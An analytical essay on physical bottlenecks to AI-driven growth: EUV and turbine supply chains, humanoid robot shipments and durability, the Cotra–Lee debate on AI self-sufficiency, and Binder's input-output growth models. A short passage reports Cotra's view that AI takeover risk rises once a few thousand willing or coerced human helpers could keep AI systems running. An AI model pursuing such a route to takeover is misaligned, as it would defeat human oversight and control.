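Lithography machines, turbines and cooling systems contain metal parts that computer-controlled (CNC) machines cut to precise shapes. A machinist writes or adapts the program, clamps the metal in place, chooses the cutting tools and measures the result. Like other labor used to make purchased inputs, this work doesn't appear in the payroll of a fab or data center.

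Saville (2026) argues that AI's supply chain depends on CNC machines and that these machines are running out of operators. He runs CloudNC, which sells software for programming them, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His claim is plausible, but it does not show that a lack of machinists is currently delaying lithography machines or turbines.

A shortage at a few small suppliers could still seriously disrupt production. The projection optics of ASML's newest machines alone contain more than 40,000 parts. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers had a 99.9 percent chance of delivering on time, and their delays were independent, the chance of all of them delivering on time would be only 0.6 percent. Companies hold spare stock to guard against late deliveries, but it runs out when production grows quickly.

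CNC machining is also a good candidate for automation because the machine already does the cutting, a computer can simulate the program beforehand, and a probe can measure the part afterward. AI that wrote reliable programs would let each machinist look after more machines. Part of the equipment limit on a fab is therefore a labor limit earlier in the supply chain.

Manufacturers do not publish how much of each lead time comes from each cause, so the table gives a qualitative judgment.

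| Input | Main causes of the wait | What more labor could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Optics capacity, testing, caution about expansion | Assembly, installation, supplier parts |
| High-bandwidth memory | Clean-room space, chipmaking machines | Fab construction, tool installation |
| Advanced packaging | Equipment, factory space | Factory construction, machine setup |
| Gas turbines | Queue of orders, castings, caution about expansion | Machining, assembly |
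| Large transformers | Custom design, winding, drying, testing | Design, winding |
| Grid connections | Studies, permits, line construction | Studies, construction |

### Why human-level AI might barely speed up chipmaking

Automating existing fabs further would add little output. They already run day and night with few people handling wafers, and as the SK hynix example showed, halving repair time might add only a few percent. Making more chips therefore requires more fabs and more lithography machines, which are subject to the delays at ASML and Zeiss. Even if AI did all the planning and engineering, concrete would still take about a month to approach full strength, and new equipment would have to run for weeks to reveal faults that develop slowly.

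Learning to use a new process also takes time, because engineers have to make real wafers to find out what goes wrong. Hundreds of steps interact in ways that simulations don't capture, and some defects appear only in large-scale production. If a test batch takes three months to make and engineers need another month to explain its defects, an AI that explained them instantly would shorten the cycle from four months to three. Capable robots wouldn't shorten the remaining three months, because the wafers spend that time in machines.

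On this view, AI might raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from, say, 14 percent a year to 18 percent, which would shorten the doubling time from a little over five years to a little over four.

The argument is convincing about how long one step takes but weaker about how many chips the industry can make. A mirror that takes six months does not limit Zeiss to two a year, because Zeiss can work on many at once. Engineers can also run several test batches at the same time, each with different settings. Long steps delay the response to new demand, but growth over several years depends on how many parallel production lines companies build. Economy-wide growth models include such construction lags, and some still allow fast growth.

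### Ways around the equipment limits

Longer running hours would help least where the shortage is worst. An EUV machine that already runs 90 percent of the time can produce at most 11 percent more. A machine shop that runs one shift, 40 hours a week, could in principle run four times as long if robots loaded the metal. Taiwanese construction crews already shorten fab projects by working around the clock, but there is no comparable evidence that longer hours would speed up the production of precision optics.

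AI companies could afford to pay more. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center capacity at about $50 billion and the price of the 3.5 EUV machines needed to make its chips at $1.2 billion. Doubling the price of those machines would add at most 2.4 percent to the total, and less in practice because they last for years. ASML will raise prices from 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. ASML has also taken on part of Zeiss's risk of overbuilding by lending it €1.91 billion and paying €1.19 billion in advance for optics.

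There is good evidence that this kind of spending expands supply over several years, but not that it could double supply every year. If 275 EUV machines were in use at the start of 2026, in the middle of Patel's range, ASML's plans would bring the total to about 535 by the end of 2028, growing it by roughly a quarter each year. Doubling the total during 2029 would take about 535 more machines, nearly five times the 110 under consideration for 2028.

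New suppliers could help with turbines sooner than with lithography. The South Korean company Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in American turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make many of them. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production. AI might shorten that, although much of the time went into making the machines accurate and reliable enough for a factory.

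Older chip generations are a more immediate option, since factories can make them without EUV machines. Patel's interviewer points out that NVIDIA's A100, a 7-nanometer chip, does about a third as many calculations per second as a much newer chip at the same numerical precision. Patel replies that the real gap is far larger, because AI models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data move between them, and newer chips keep more of the work on one piece of silicon. He still thinks companies might go back to 7 nanometers if computing power became valuable enough. Chinese chipmakers already produce 7-nanometer chips with ASML's older machines, and Huawei puts two dies in one package to make up some of the difference in performance.

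The best evidence is for getting more computation from each wafer. ASML sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and its service and upgrade sales rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. Chip design matters even more. Patel says NVIDIA's Blackwell chips run some large models about 20 times as fast as the earlier Hopper chips when each user gets 100 words or word fragments per second. Both generations use the same manufacturing process, so the gain comes from better design and faster connections. Better software can also raise the output of chips already in use.

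Users could also get more from each chip by accepting slower answers. Patel estimates that Anthropic could cut the price of its Opus 4.6 model to a quarter or a fifth by running it at about half speed, though he thinks few customers want that. Replacing HBM with ordinary DRAM would be more drastic. Each wafer would yield three or four times as much memory, but it would send data to the processor at only a twentieth to a fortieth of the rate, leaving the processor idle much of the time.

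These gains multiply with the growth in equipment. If each year the number of EUV machines rises by a quarter and the computing power per wafer doubles, the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year. But a yearly doubling per wafer is optimistic, and the 20-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell comes from a workload that suits the newer chips especially well.

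## Expert forecasts of production without human workers

Forecasts of when an AI industry could run without people rest on informed judgment, because no such industry exists to observe. In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could keep their hardware running and go on expanding it, doing everything from mining quartz to building power plants. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

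Part of the gap comes from a route in Cotra's forecast in which superintelligent AI invents tiny self-replicating machines and skips ordinary robots altogether. Lee doubts that AI could discover such technology so quickly. Cotra also expects fast adoption. On Planned Obsolescence, she guesses that once AI is capable enough, regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. That looks optimistic, given that Zeiss, a company in the same industry, needed four years to open one building.

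### When the growth starts to count

Lee estimates that getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects that companies will ship more than 50,000 humanoid robots this year. If shipments then doubled every year and no robot wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040, a timeline similar to Lee's. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts that shipments will nearly double each year on average, from over 18,000 robots in 2025 to over 510,000 in 2030.

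The two disagree less about how fast production can grow than about when that growth will start to matter. Lee thinks no existing humanoid comes close to matching the human body's ability and durability. If his median of 50 years follows this path, he expects the first adequate prototype in 30 to 40 years. He accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he doesn't accept that reliability improves on schedule. He says Waymo's self-driving software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 percent.

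### Robots shipped and what they cost

Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. It counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Other counts for the first half range from about 19,100 worldwide to more than 40,000 from China alone. The lower figure is from TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). The higher one is from a Chinese industry body, and Tao and Zhang (2026) report it in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. The organizations probably define a humanoid differently.

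Few of these robots do industrial work. Counterpoint Research puts entertainment, research and data collection at more than 60 percent of shipments, manufacturing at 13 percent and logistics at 5 percent. That is about 4,000 robots for factories and warehouses worldwide in half a year. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" could include robots that greet shoppers.

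Prices have fallen quickly, partly because the robots have become smaller. The Chinese maker Unitree sold five full-size robots in 2023 for nearly 600,000 yuan (about $90,000) each, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that the company's average price was 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in the first three quarters of 2025. By then Unitree was also selling the child-sized G1, which costs about $13,500, so the average is a poor guide to the price of a robot that could replace an adult technician.

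### Hands and control

Cotra suspects that humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because their "brains" are bad, as was the case with self-driving cars. Lee puts more weight on the body, because the human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, added an argument she attributes to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that robots lack the sensors even to record the touch data they would need for training. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar does for cars.

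Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees with Cotra. People have used remote-controlled manipulators on radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. Remote control is a good test of a machine's body because a skilled person does the thinking. But the manipulators worked where people could not, so their slowness and expense mattered little, and many amputees still have one natural hand.

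The robot company Figure has more direct evidence for Cotra's view. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behavior. The improvement came from better training rather than better hands. However, the tasks were tidying rooms, folding towels and making beds, where small errors matter far less than they do in a vacuum seal.

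Tesla has trouble with both the hands and the AI of its Optimus robot. Elon Musk called the hand the main hardware problem, because the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla is also still working on the AI architecture, and plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks. By August it was making several hundred a week, mostly for testing and data collection. The robots in its factories do specific tasks under supervision, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which cites The Information.

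The best factory results are for narrow jobs and are reported by the companies that make the robots. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), PIABOT Robotics reports that its G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. An error-free run of that length is still compatible with an error rate of about one in 760 tasks. On another line, a G2 cut the time to tap holes in a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

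Aitu, which makes sewing robots, reports a 97 percent success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric, or about one failure every 33 pieces. Its chief executive put the robot's efficiency at only 20 to 30 percent of a worker's, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Maintaining a fab's tools involves a lot of screws, which the same report describes as still hard for humanoids because the threads have to line up. When a nut is slightly off, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand.

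### Wear and repair

Lee considers durability as important as dexterity. A human body heals after a cut and can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor fails every week would not be worth buying.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person and lasts that long. The table shows the value of the work such a robot would do before it wears out, ignoring the cost of power, repairs and supervision.

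| Speed compared with a person | Lasts one month | Lasts one year | Lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5,400 | $65,700 | $328,500 |
| 100% | $21,600 | $262,800 | $1.3 million |

A slow robot that lasts a year earns back twice its price, but a fast one that lasts a month never earns back its price. Musk said Tesla still has to make sure its robots don't wear out after a month of use. Durability also limits how many robots are at work at any time. Tesla designed its production line to make a million robots a year, which would sustain 5 million working robots if each lasted five years, but only about 83,000 if each lasted a month.

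Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, though people might first have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Small tasks in many places

Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to sustain a large AI population, with millions of robots doing the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps millions or tens of millions, because jobs like climbing telephone poles to replace cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them are too scattered for one group to cover.

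Binder is less worried about leftover tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This is right if people can move to the remaining work and learn it, but in Lee's examples they can't easily do so.

Cotra and Lee also expect different kinds of robots. Cotra compares physical work to cognitive work, where programmers first automated tasks such as arithmetic and chess separately. Later, a single kind of training on very broad data produced systems that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. If robots follow the same pattern, nobody will need a separate business case for automating each obscure step in the supply chain. Lee expects specialized robots to stay cheaper, with a person nearby to load and repair them. So far,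 the robots that drive piles, drill floors and service etching tools fit Lee's description.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In Lee's thought experiment, the chip industry loses all its staff but keeps its machines and textbooks. The experiment is about the loss of unwritten knowledge rather than manual labor. The 潮新闻 report has a similar example from chemical plants, where experienced workers know at once what a certain level of vibration or noise means.

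His guess that a restart could take decades is plausible for people with no teachers. Automation would be easier, because the experts would still be there while AI learned. TSMC's first Arizona fab began production less than four years after construction started, with help from more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan. This suggests that experienced people can pass on the knowledge within years.

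Cotra first replies that companies would already have trained AI on this work because doing so is profitable. A fab could record a tool's sensor readings, what the technician did and whether the repair held, then reward the AI for choosing repairs that work. SK hynix's maintenance software already draws on its engineers' past judgments. The method should work well for common faults, but a fault that occurs once in five years provides almost no data to learn from. The method also needs the cooperation of workers whose bargaining power depends on what they know, and a small supplier may never find it worthwhile.

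Her second reply is that AI may rediscover by trial and error what the experts knew. She predicts on Planned Obsolescence that AI research done by AI will produce systems that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

Faster learning would not speed up the experiments. In Lam Research's simulated etching game, the best engineer spent $105,000 to find a recipe for one step. At that price, 500 steps would cost about $50 million, a small fraction of the price of a fab. Time is the greater obstacle. If a full test batch takes three months and the AI needs 20 rounds, each building on the last, the rounds take five years. That would be a serious delay for Cotra's ten-year forecast, but it is much less than the decades Lee has in mind.

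### AI as the expert and people as the hands

AI could replace human expertise in manual jobs before robots can do the physical work. In AI-directed human labor, a worker wears a camera and an earpiece, and an AI system watches the job and explains what to do next. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse.

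*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought calls a rough research note, estimates that AI direction of human workers could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. The estimate multiplies three gains: individual workers become twice as productive, better-run firms triple output, and office workers who switch to manual work double the manual workforce. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. Forethought gives no time frame, but says AI direction could in principle spread quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

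Each factor is open to doubt. In studies cited in the footnotes to *The Industrial Explosion*, workers three standard deviations above average, about one in 740, produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. To double productivity, an ordinary worker with an earpiece would therefore have to outproduce almost everyone working today. Some of the best workers' advantage comes from strength or practice, which advice can't supply. A commenter objected that the best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the estimate too low. That would justify a higher estimate only where their advantage comes from knowing what to do.

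The factor of three for firms comes from comparing average firms with leading ones, which may also have better equipment and workers. That factor can't apply to TSMC or ASML, because they are already the leading firms. The doubling of the workforce is a guess, and depends on how many office workers AI displaces and whether they take manual jobs.

A more basic problem is that multiplying the factors treats output as proportional to labor, although extra workers need machines. Suppose that better management triples the output of workers and machines alike, and that effective labor quadruples while the machines stay the same. With σ at 0.5 and labor's share at 55 percent, its level in American manufacturing in 2011, output rises by a factor of

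3 × 1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55/4) = 5.1.

The same calculation gives a rise of only 13 percent for a leading fab, where labor is 15 percent of production cost and better management adds nothing.

The gains could be much larger where a shortage of expertise limits production. An AI system that checked apprentices' wiring through a camera could let one experienced electrician supervise many more beginners. Builders could adopt it without waiting for better robots, though it would do little to shorten the wait for transformers.

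### What would change their minds

Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, and Cotra bases hers on the pace of progress in AI. This choice of comparison strongly affects the forecast. Neither used a model or a set of similar past cases, so the exact percentages carry little information. The debate is more useful for identifying what to watch, on which the two largely agree.

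Lee would shift toward Cotra's view if the number of humanoid robots grew rapidly, even if they weren't very good, and especially if they became cheap to buy and repair. Rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would support his own view that people will keep an essential role. Cotra would forecast a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She also wants to see robots of any kind take over more tasks at TSMC and in power production.

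By these tests, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The growth in shipments counts against Lee's argument, but most of the robots went to stages, laboratories and public venues. Figure's home trials are the kind of progress that Cotra expected. The most informative numbers for Lee's argument would be how long a humanoid lasts in daily factory use and how much it costs to repair, but the makers' announcements give no good figures on either. Samsung's plan to put robots to work in its fabs from 2028 will test Cotra's argument.

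Cotra would also like someone to track how many people the AI industry can't do without. She guesses it is tens of millions today. She thinks the risk of an AI takeover would change well before the number reached zero, because once a few thousand people were enough, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep the AI systems running.

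## Growth models built from input-output tables

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could run production without people. How fast production would then grow is a separate question. Once robots do the work, an economy can build more workers, so growth depends on how quickly factories, machines and power plants can produce more of themselves. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving calculates that a fully automated American economy could double about once a year, even without other new technology.

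### A two-industry example

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what industries buy from each other, in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder. With added figures on the equipment each industry owns, economists can also use such a table to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it used all its output to expand. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method for calculating this maximum rate.

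A hypothetical economy has only two industries, one that makes machines and one that produces power. Robots, which count as machines, do all the work. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Machine industry | Power industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 100 | 20 |
| Power used per year | 20 | 0 |
| Machines used up as parts per year | 30 | 0 |
| Machines installed | 60 | 80 |
| Machines that wear out per year | 6 | 8 |

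Of the 100 in new machines, 30 become parts and 14 replace worn-out machines, which leaves 56 for expansion. The two industries have 140 in machines installed, so they can grow by 56 ÷ 140, or 40 percent a year. They can sustain this rate indefinitely if they divide the new machines in proportion to what each already has. No other mix grows faster in the long run, because extra machine factories would lack power and extra power plants would lack customers.

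With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the materials and services an industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it must own. The von Neumann growth rate is the value of g at which the equation holds with every industry producing something. In the example, g is 0.4, so output doubles every 0.69 ÷ g years, or 1.7 years, if growth compounds continuously.

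### A doubling every year

Binder applies this equation to 398 American industries, using government tables for 2017. The calculation assumes that robots and computing replace every worker, all other production methods stay the same, and all output is reinvested.

A robot body costs $30,000 in Binder's central case. It works nearly around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers. The AI that controls it runs in a data center, where a server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment, and replaces about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers assumes that matching a human brain takes about a quadrillion calculations per second.

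| Use of existing equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (years) | Growth rate with tenfold robot and computing costs | Doubling time with tenfold costs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at present | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.26 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.0 |

A rate of 0.56 makes the economy 75 percent larger after a year, and a rate of 0.79 makes it 120 percent larger. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out capital, and because investors have little reason to build factories that nobody could staff.

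In his later essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but his own table shows that it would slow growth by about 40 percent. The increase may also be more than tenfold, because the estimate of the brain's computing power has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If the central figure is in the middle of that range, AI could need 100 times more computing per worker than the central figure implies. Binder, commenting as djbinder, accepts that a 1,000-fold increase could be a strong drag on growth, but expects computing costs to fall quickly.

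Delays and scarce resources slow growth less than one might expect. Binder doubles the equipment needed for mining and fossil fuels, then adds a delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Together, these lower the annual growth rate with around-the-clock use from 0.79 to 0.59, which means doubling every 1.2 years. Replacing the whole grid with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs, would by itself lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.45. A reliable solar grid would need more storage to last through the night, which would slow growth further.

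Data from other countries give similar results. In a coarser version of the calculation with free labor, the rate ranges from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. Binder sets aside higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of data problems. Forethought also estimates that an automated industrial base could copy itself in about a year. These estimates all assume full automation, so their agreement is not evidence about whether or when it will happen.

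### Getting there from today's economy

In an economy growing at the maximum rate, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, up from 1.1 percent today, and construction nearly 20 percent, up from 4.7 percent. To reach that rate, today's economy would first have to expand both industries while still supplying its people.

The two-industry example shows why this takes time. Suppose households also use 40 of power a year. The power industry now has to produce 60 and needs 240 in machines. Replacing worn-out machines takes 30 of the machine industry's output instead of 14, so only 40 is left for expansion. If household use stays constant and all the new machines go into making more machines and the power this requires, machine output doubles in 2.2 years. Power output takes 4.1 years to double, because the machine industry's power use has to quadruple from 20 to 80 before power output reaches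 120. The next doubling of power output takes only 2.4 years, because households then use a third of the power instead of two thirds.

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* builds such a model for 71 American industries. Binder holds consumption and net exports at their present level and has an imaginary planner choose the investments that produce the fastest growth. In the model, machinery and metals double within months. Electricity and other utilities take 4.3 years to double if equipment is used as much as it is now, or 2.4 years if it runs around the clock. Their second doubling takes another 1.9 or 1.4 years, respectively.

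Those figures assume that new equipment works as soon as someone pays for it. The next table gives the number of years until utilities first double, with delays included, consumption allowed to grow, and equipment in use around the clock.

| Share of output saved and invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Binder considers four to five years most plausible. With half of output invested and a half-year delay, the second doubling takes another 2.3 years. Private investment is now about 18 percent of American output, so even the lower row assumes a large increase in saving. Saving could plausibly rise that much if robots make investment extremely profitable or if countries compete for industrial power, but the input-output tables can't show how much people would save.

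The delays may also be too short. Binder reasons that the effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. Exyte says an American fab takes 24 months to build, which implies a one-year delay, the longest in the table, and permits add to it. A half-year delay therefore requires robots that build about twice as fast as today's crews.

### Why power is slowest

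Utilities are slow to expand partly because they are already large. American machinery output is so small compared with what rapid growth requires that a few months of investment can double it. Electricity output starts much larger, and most of it already goes to users whose living standards the planner may not reduce.

Power also needs far more equipment. The present grid has a capital intensity of 7.6 in Binder's data, which means $7.60 of plants and lines for every dollar of yearly output. Power plants also have less to gain from longer hours, since many already run at night. In Binder's data, utilities operate about 140 hours a week, compared with 40 for construction, where robots could extend work into the night.

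Tearing down existing buildings for materials would save at most a few months, because most buildings are in use and houses contain little that a power plant needs.

Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the size of the economy because everything else requires it. This measure may understate how fast AI can grow at first, since data centers use only a small part of all electricity and could outbid other users for more. AI computing could then double well before total power does. But an industry that keeps doubling soon runs out of resources to take from others, as data center builders would run out of electricians to hire away from other industries.

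### What the calculation leaves out

Binder assumes full automation rather than arguing that it will happen. He says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't, and that they may be right. Vasco Grilo, sharing Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about its likelihood. That is a fair summary. The calculation counters the claim that an automated economy would still grow by only a few percent a year, but not Lee's doubts about whether the robots will be good and durable enough.

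Automation is also already mature when the transition starts. In Part 2, the planner has more than 20 million robots after about four years, while companies will ship perhaps 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Binder acknowledges that early construction could be slower while builders learn new techniques. But companies will probably have built many robots and automated factories before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

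The 2017 tables describe factories designed for people. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder estimates that if companies redesigned production for cheap robots, the growth rate would be 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The least speculative part of this gain comes from leaving out offices, staff services and other things that only people need. Assuming the fastest demonstrated building times, these omissions raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

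The rest is more speculative. Robots might use older methods that need more labor and less equipment, like those of a 1947 steel mill. Companies might also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. But Binder's limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Another part of the calculation uses published values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, to predict what firms would do if labor cost 8 percent of today's wages. Economists estimated those values from much smaller wage differences, and Binder warns against taking the results too seriously.

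### Are chips the bottleneck?

The tables are least informative about the products AI needs most. They cover 398 industries, but the data on how much equipment each industry owns cover only about 70 broad groups. The model therefore assigns a leading-edge fab the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics factory. The tables also measure machinery in dollars, so the model can't show whether the machine industry could make more EUV lithography machines as easily as it makes other equipment.

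*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer who works on AI at a Samsung fab in the United States, is the source of the earlier estimate that AI might raise the growth of advanced chip capacity only from 14 percent a year to 17 or 18 percent. The estimate assumes AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed and has capable humanoid robots. The engineer calls it ultimately a guess.

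The engineer's estimate is closer to Binder's forecast for the early years than it appears. At 18 percent a year, chip capacity doubles in about four years, roughly as long as Binder forecasts for the first doubling of utilities. The larger disagreement is about later years, when Binder expects growth to speed up as the economy builds more of the industries that make equipment. The engineer's estimate covers only two or three years, so it does not rule this out.

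Binder answers the chip objection in a comment, arguing that semiconductors are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic costs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by working on more machines at once. He adds that he hasn't investigated the question in detail and might be missing a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector."

The answer works for cost. If chips are a small part of the total, an economy could spend several times as much on them and still grow quickly. But a small share of cost does not show that the money can buy enough lithography machines in time, just as labor's small share of a fab's costs does not show that the fab could run without workers. Part 3 includes the time to process wafers and commission a fab but deliberately leaves out order backlogs, because they reflect a queue rather than the time needed to build a machine.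 Leaving them out is reasonable for the long-run growth rate, but less so for the first few years, when the machine maker has to expand its own factories before the queue gets shorter.

If AI replaced 160 million workers, about the size of the American workforce, it would need 1.2 million servers at 130 workers per server. At Binder's figure of 12 kilowatts each, the servers would draw about 15 gigawatts. At Patel's upper limit of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030, the first 15 gigawatts would take about a month to produce. If the automated workforce then doubled every year, the additions would be 15, 30, 60, 120 and 240 gigawatts. By this rough estimate, chips would become a bottleneck in the fifth year, unless ASML had expanded further or chips had improved.

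If AI needs 100 times as much computing per worker, the first step alone takes about 1,500 gigawatts, or more than seven years of production. The answer depends heavily on how much computing replaces a worker, which nobody knows well. It also depends on what the chips are for. Data centers make up only 0.5 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy because he includes just enough computing to do the work. AI companies that want to train better models would need many more chips and could reach the limit much earlier.

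### If people still do one task in twenty

Full automation may not be necessary. Binder argues that if people still did one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and that AI will probably have learned the last tasks by then.

The arithmetic works if each task takes the same amount of labor. If 100 workers divide their time equally among 20 tasks, each task gets the work of five people. After machines take over 19 tasks, all 100 people can do the last one, 20 times as many as before. The argument is conservative in one respect, since it assumes that each unit of output will always need the same amount of human work.

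But the freed workers have to be able to do the remaining task. If only a share r of them can learn it and move to where it arises, production can grow by a factor of

1 + 19r

before labor runs short. If half can do so, the factor is 10.5. If a tenth can, it is 2.9, and if nobody can, production can't grow at all without new workers. Since the last tasks to resist automation may well be those that take the longest to learn, a low r is plausible for some of them.

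Automation may also free fewer workers than the share of automated tasks suggests. In the earlier example, robots handle 95 percent of a fab's unplanned repairs, but the fab still needs 84 specialists to cover every kind of fault around the clock. If it had 168 before, automation has freed half, enough to staff one more such fab rather than the 19 that a 95 percent cut in staff would allow.

An average over the whole economy can also hide a shortage in one place. If Zeiss could at most double its small group of optics specialists, ASML would get no more than twice as many lenses and mirrors, even with millions of spare workers elsewhere, unless each specialist could produce more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that such "weak links" limit a growth explosion. They find that in the United States, capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least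 3 percentage points a year faster than labor's. If that continues, productivity in the tasks left to people will fall further behind productivity in automated tasks.

Whether AI would learn the last tasks in time depends on how fast the economy grows. A 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings, so at one doubling a year, AI would have a little more than four years to learn them. Starting from today's economy, it would have longer. In Binder's model, with half of output invested and a half-year delay, utilities double for the second time after 6.6 years. If later doublings take 20 months each, his figure for an automated economy that reinvests half its output, the 20-fold mark comes after about ten years. If only a tenth of the freed workers can do the remaining task, the shortage arrives after five or six years, before power has doubled twice.

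## What the elasticities imply for the speed of AI takeoff

Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year, but its growth doesn't speed up because his calculation leaves out new technology. In a takeoff, each advance in AI would bring the next one sooner. The share of research and production work AI would have to do for that to happen depends on σ. If σ is 1, a surprisingly small share is enough. If σ is 0.3 or 0.5, AI has to keep taking over new tasks or the acceleration fades.

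Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter already grows about 2.5-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold. For software, it uses an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, which is like having three times as many chips. If the same gains apply to running models, the supply of AI labor (the amount of work that AI systems can do) grows about 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year, and a takeoff would have to be faster than that.

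### The condition for explosive growth

Davidson and colleagues model an economy in which several fields of research speed each other up. For example, better software lets the same chips do more research, and some of that research improves the chips. Growth is explosive when the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues give a general condition for this, using a matrix of how strongly progress in each area speeds up progress in every other. Growth is explosive if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

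A simplified version needs only addition. Suppose that

AI labor = number of chips × performance per chip × software efficiency.

With σ at 1, which is Davidson and colleagues' baseline, a 10 percent rise in AI labor raises research effort by 2 percent in a field where AI does 20 percent of the work. Growth is then explosive if

f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + E > 1.

Here f_S and f_H are the shares of software and hardware research that AI does. The returns r_S and r_H are the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. E represents the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips. If the sum is 1.2, a 10 percent rise in AI labor eventually leads to a further rise of 12 percent, and each later rise is larger than the last. If the sum is 0.8, the further rise is 8 percent, and later rises keep shrinking.

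The economic loop has two parts:

E = f_Y + f_G × r_G ÷ (1 − α).

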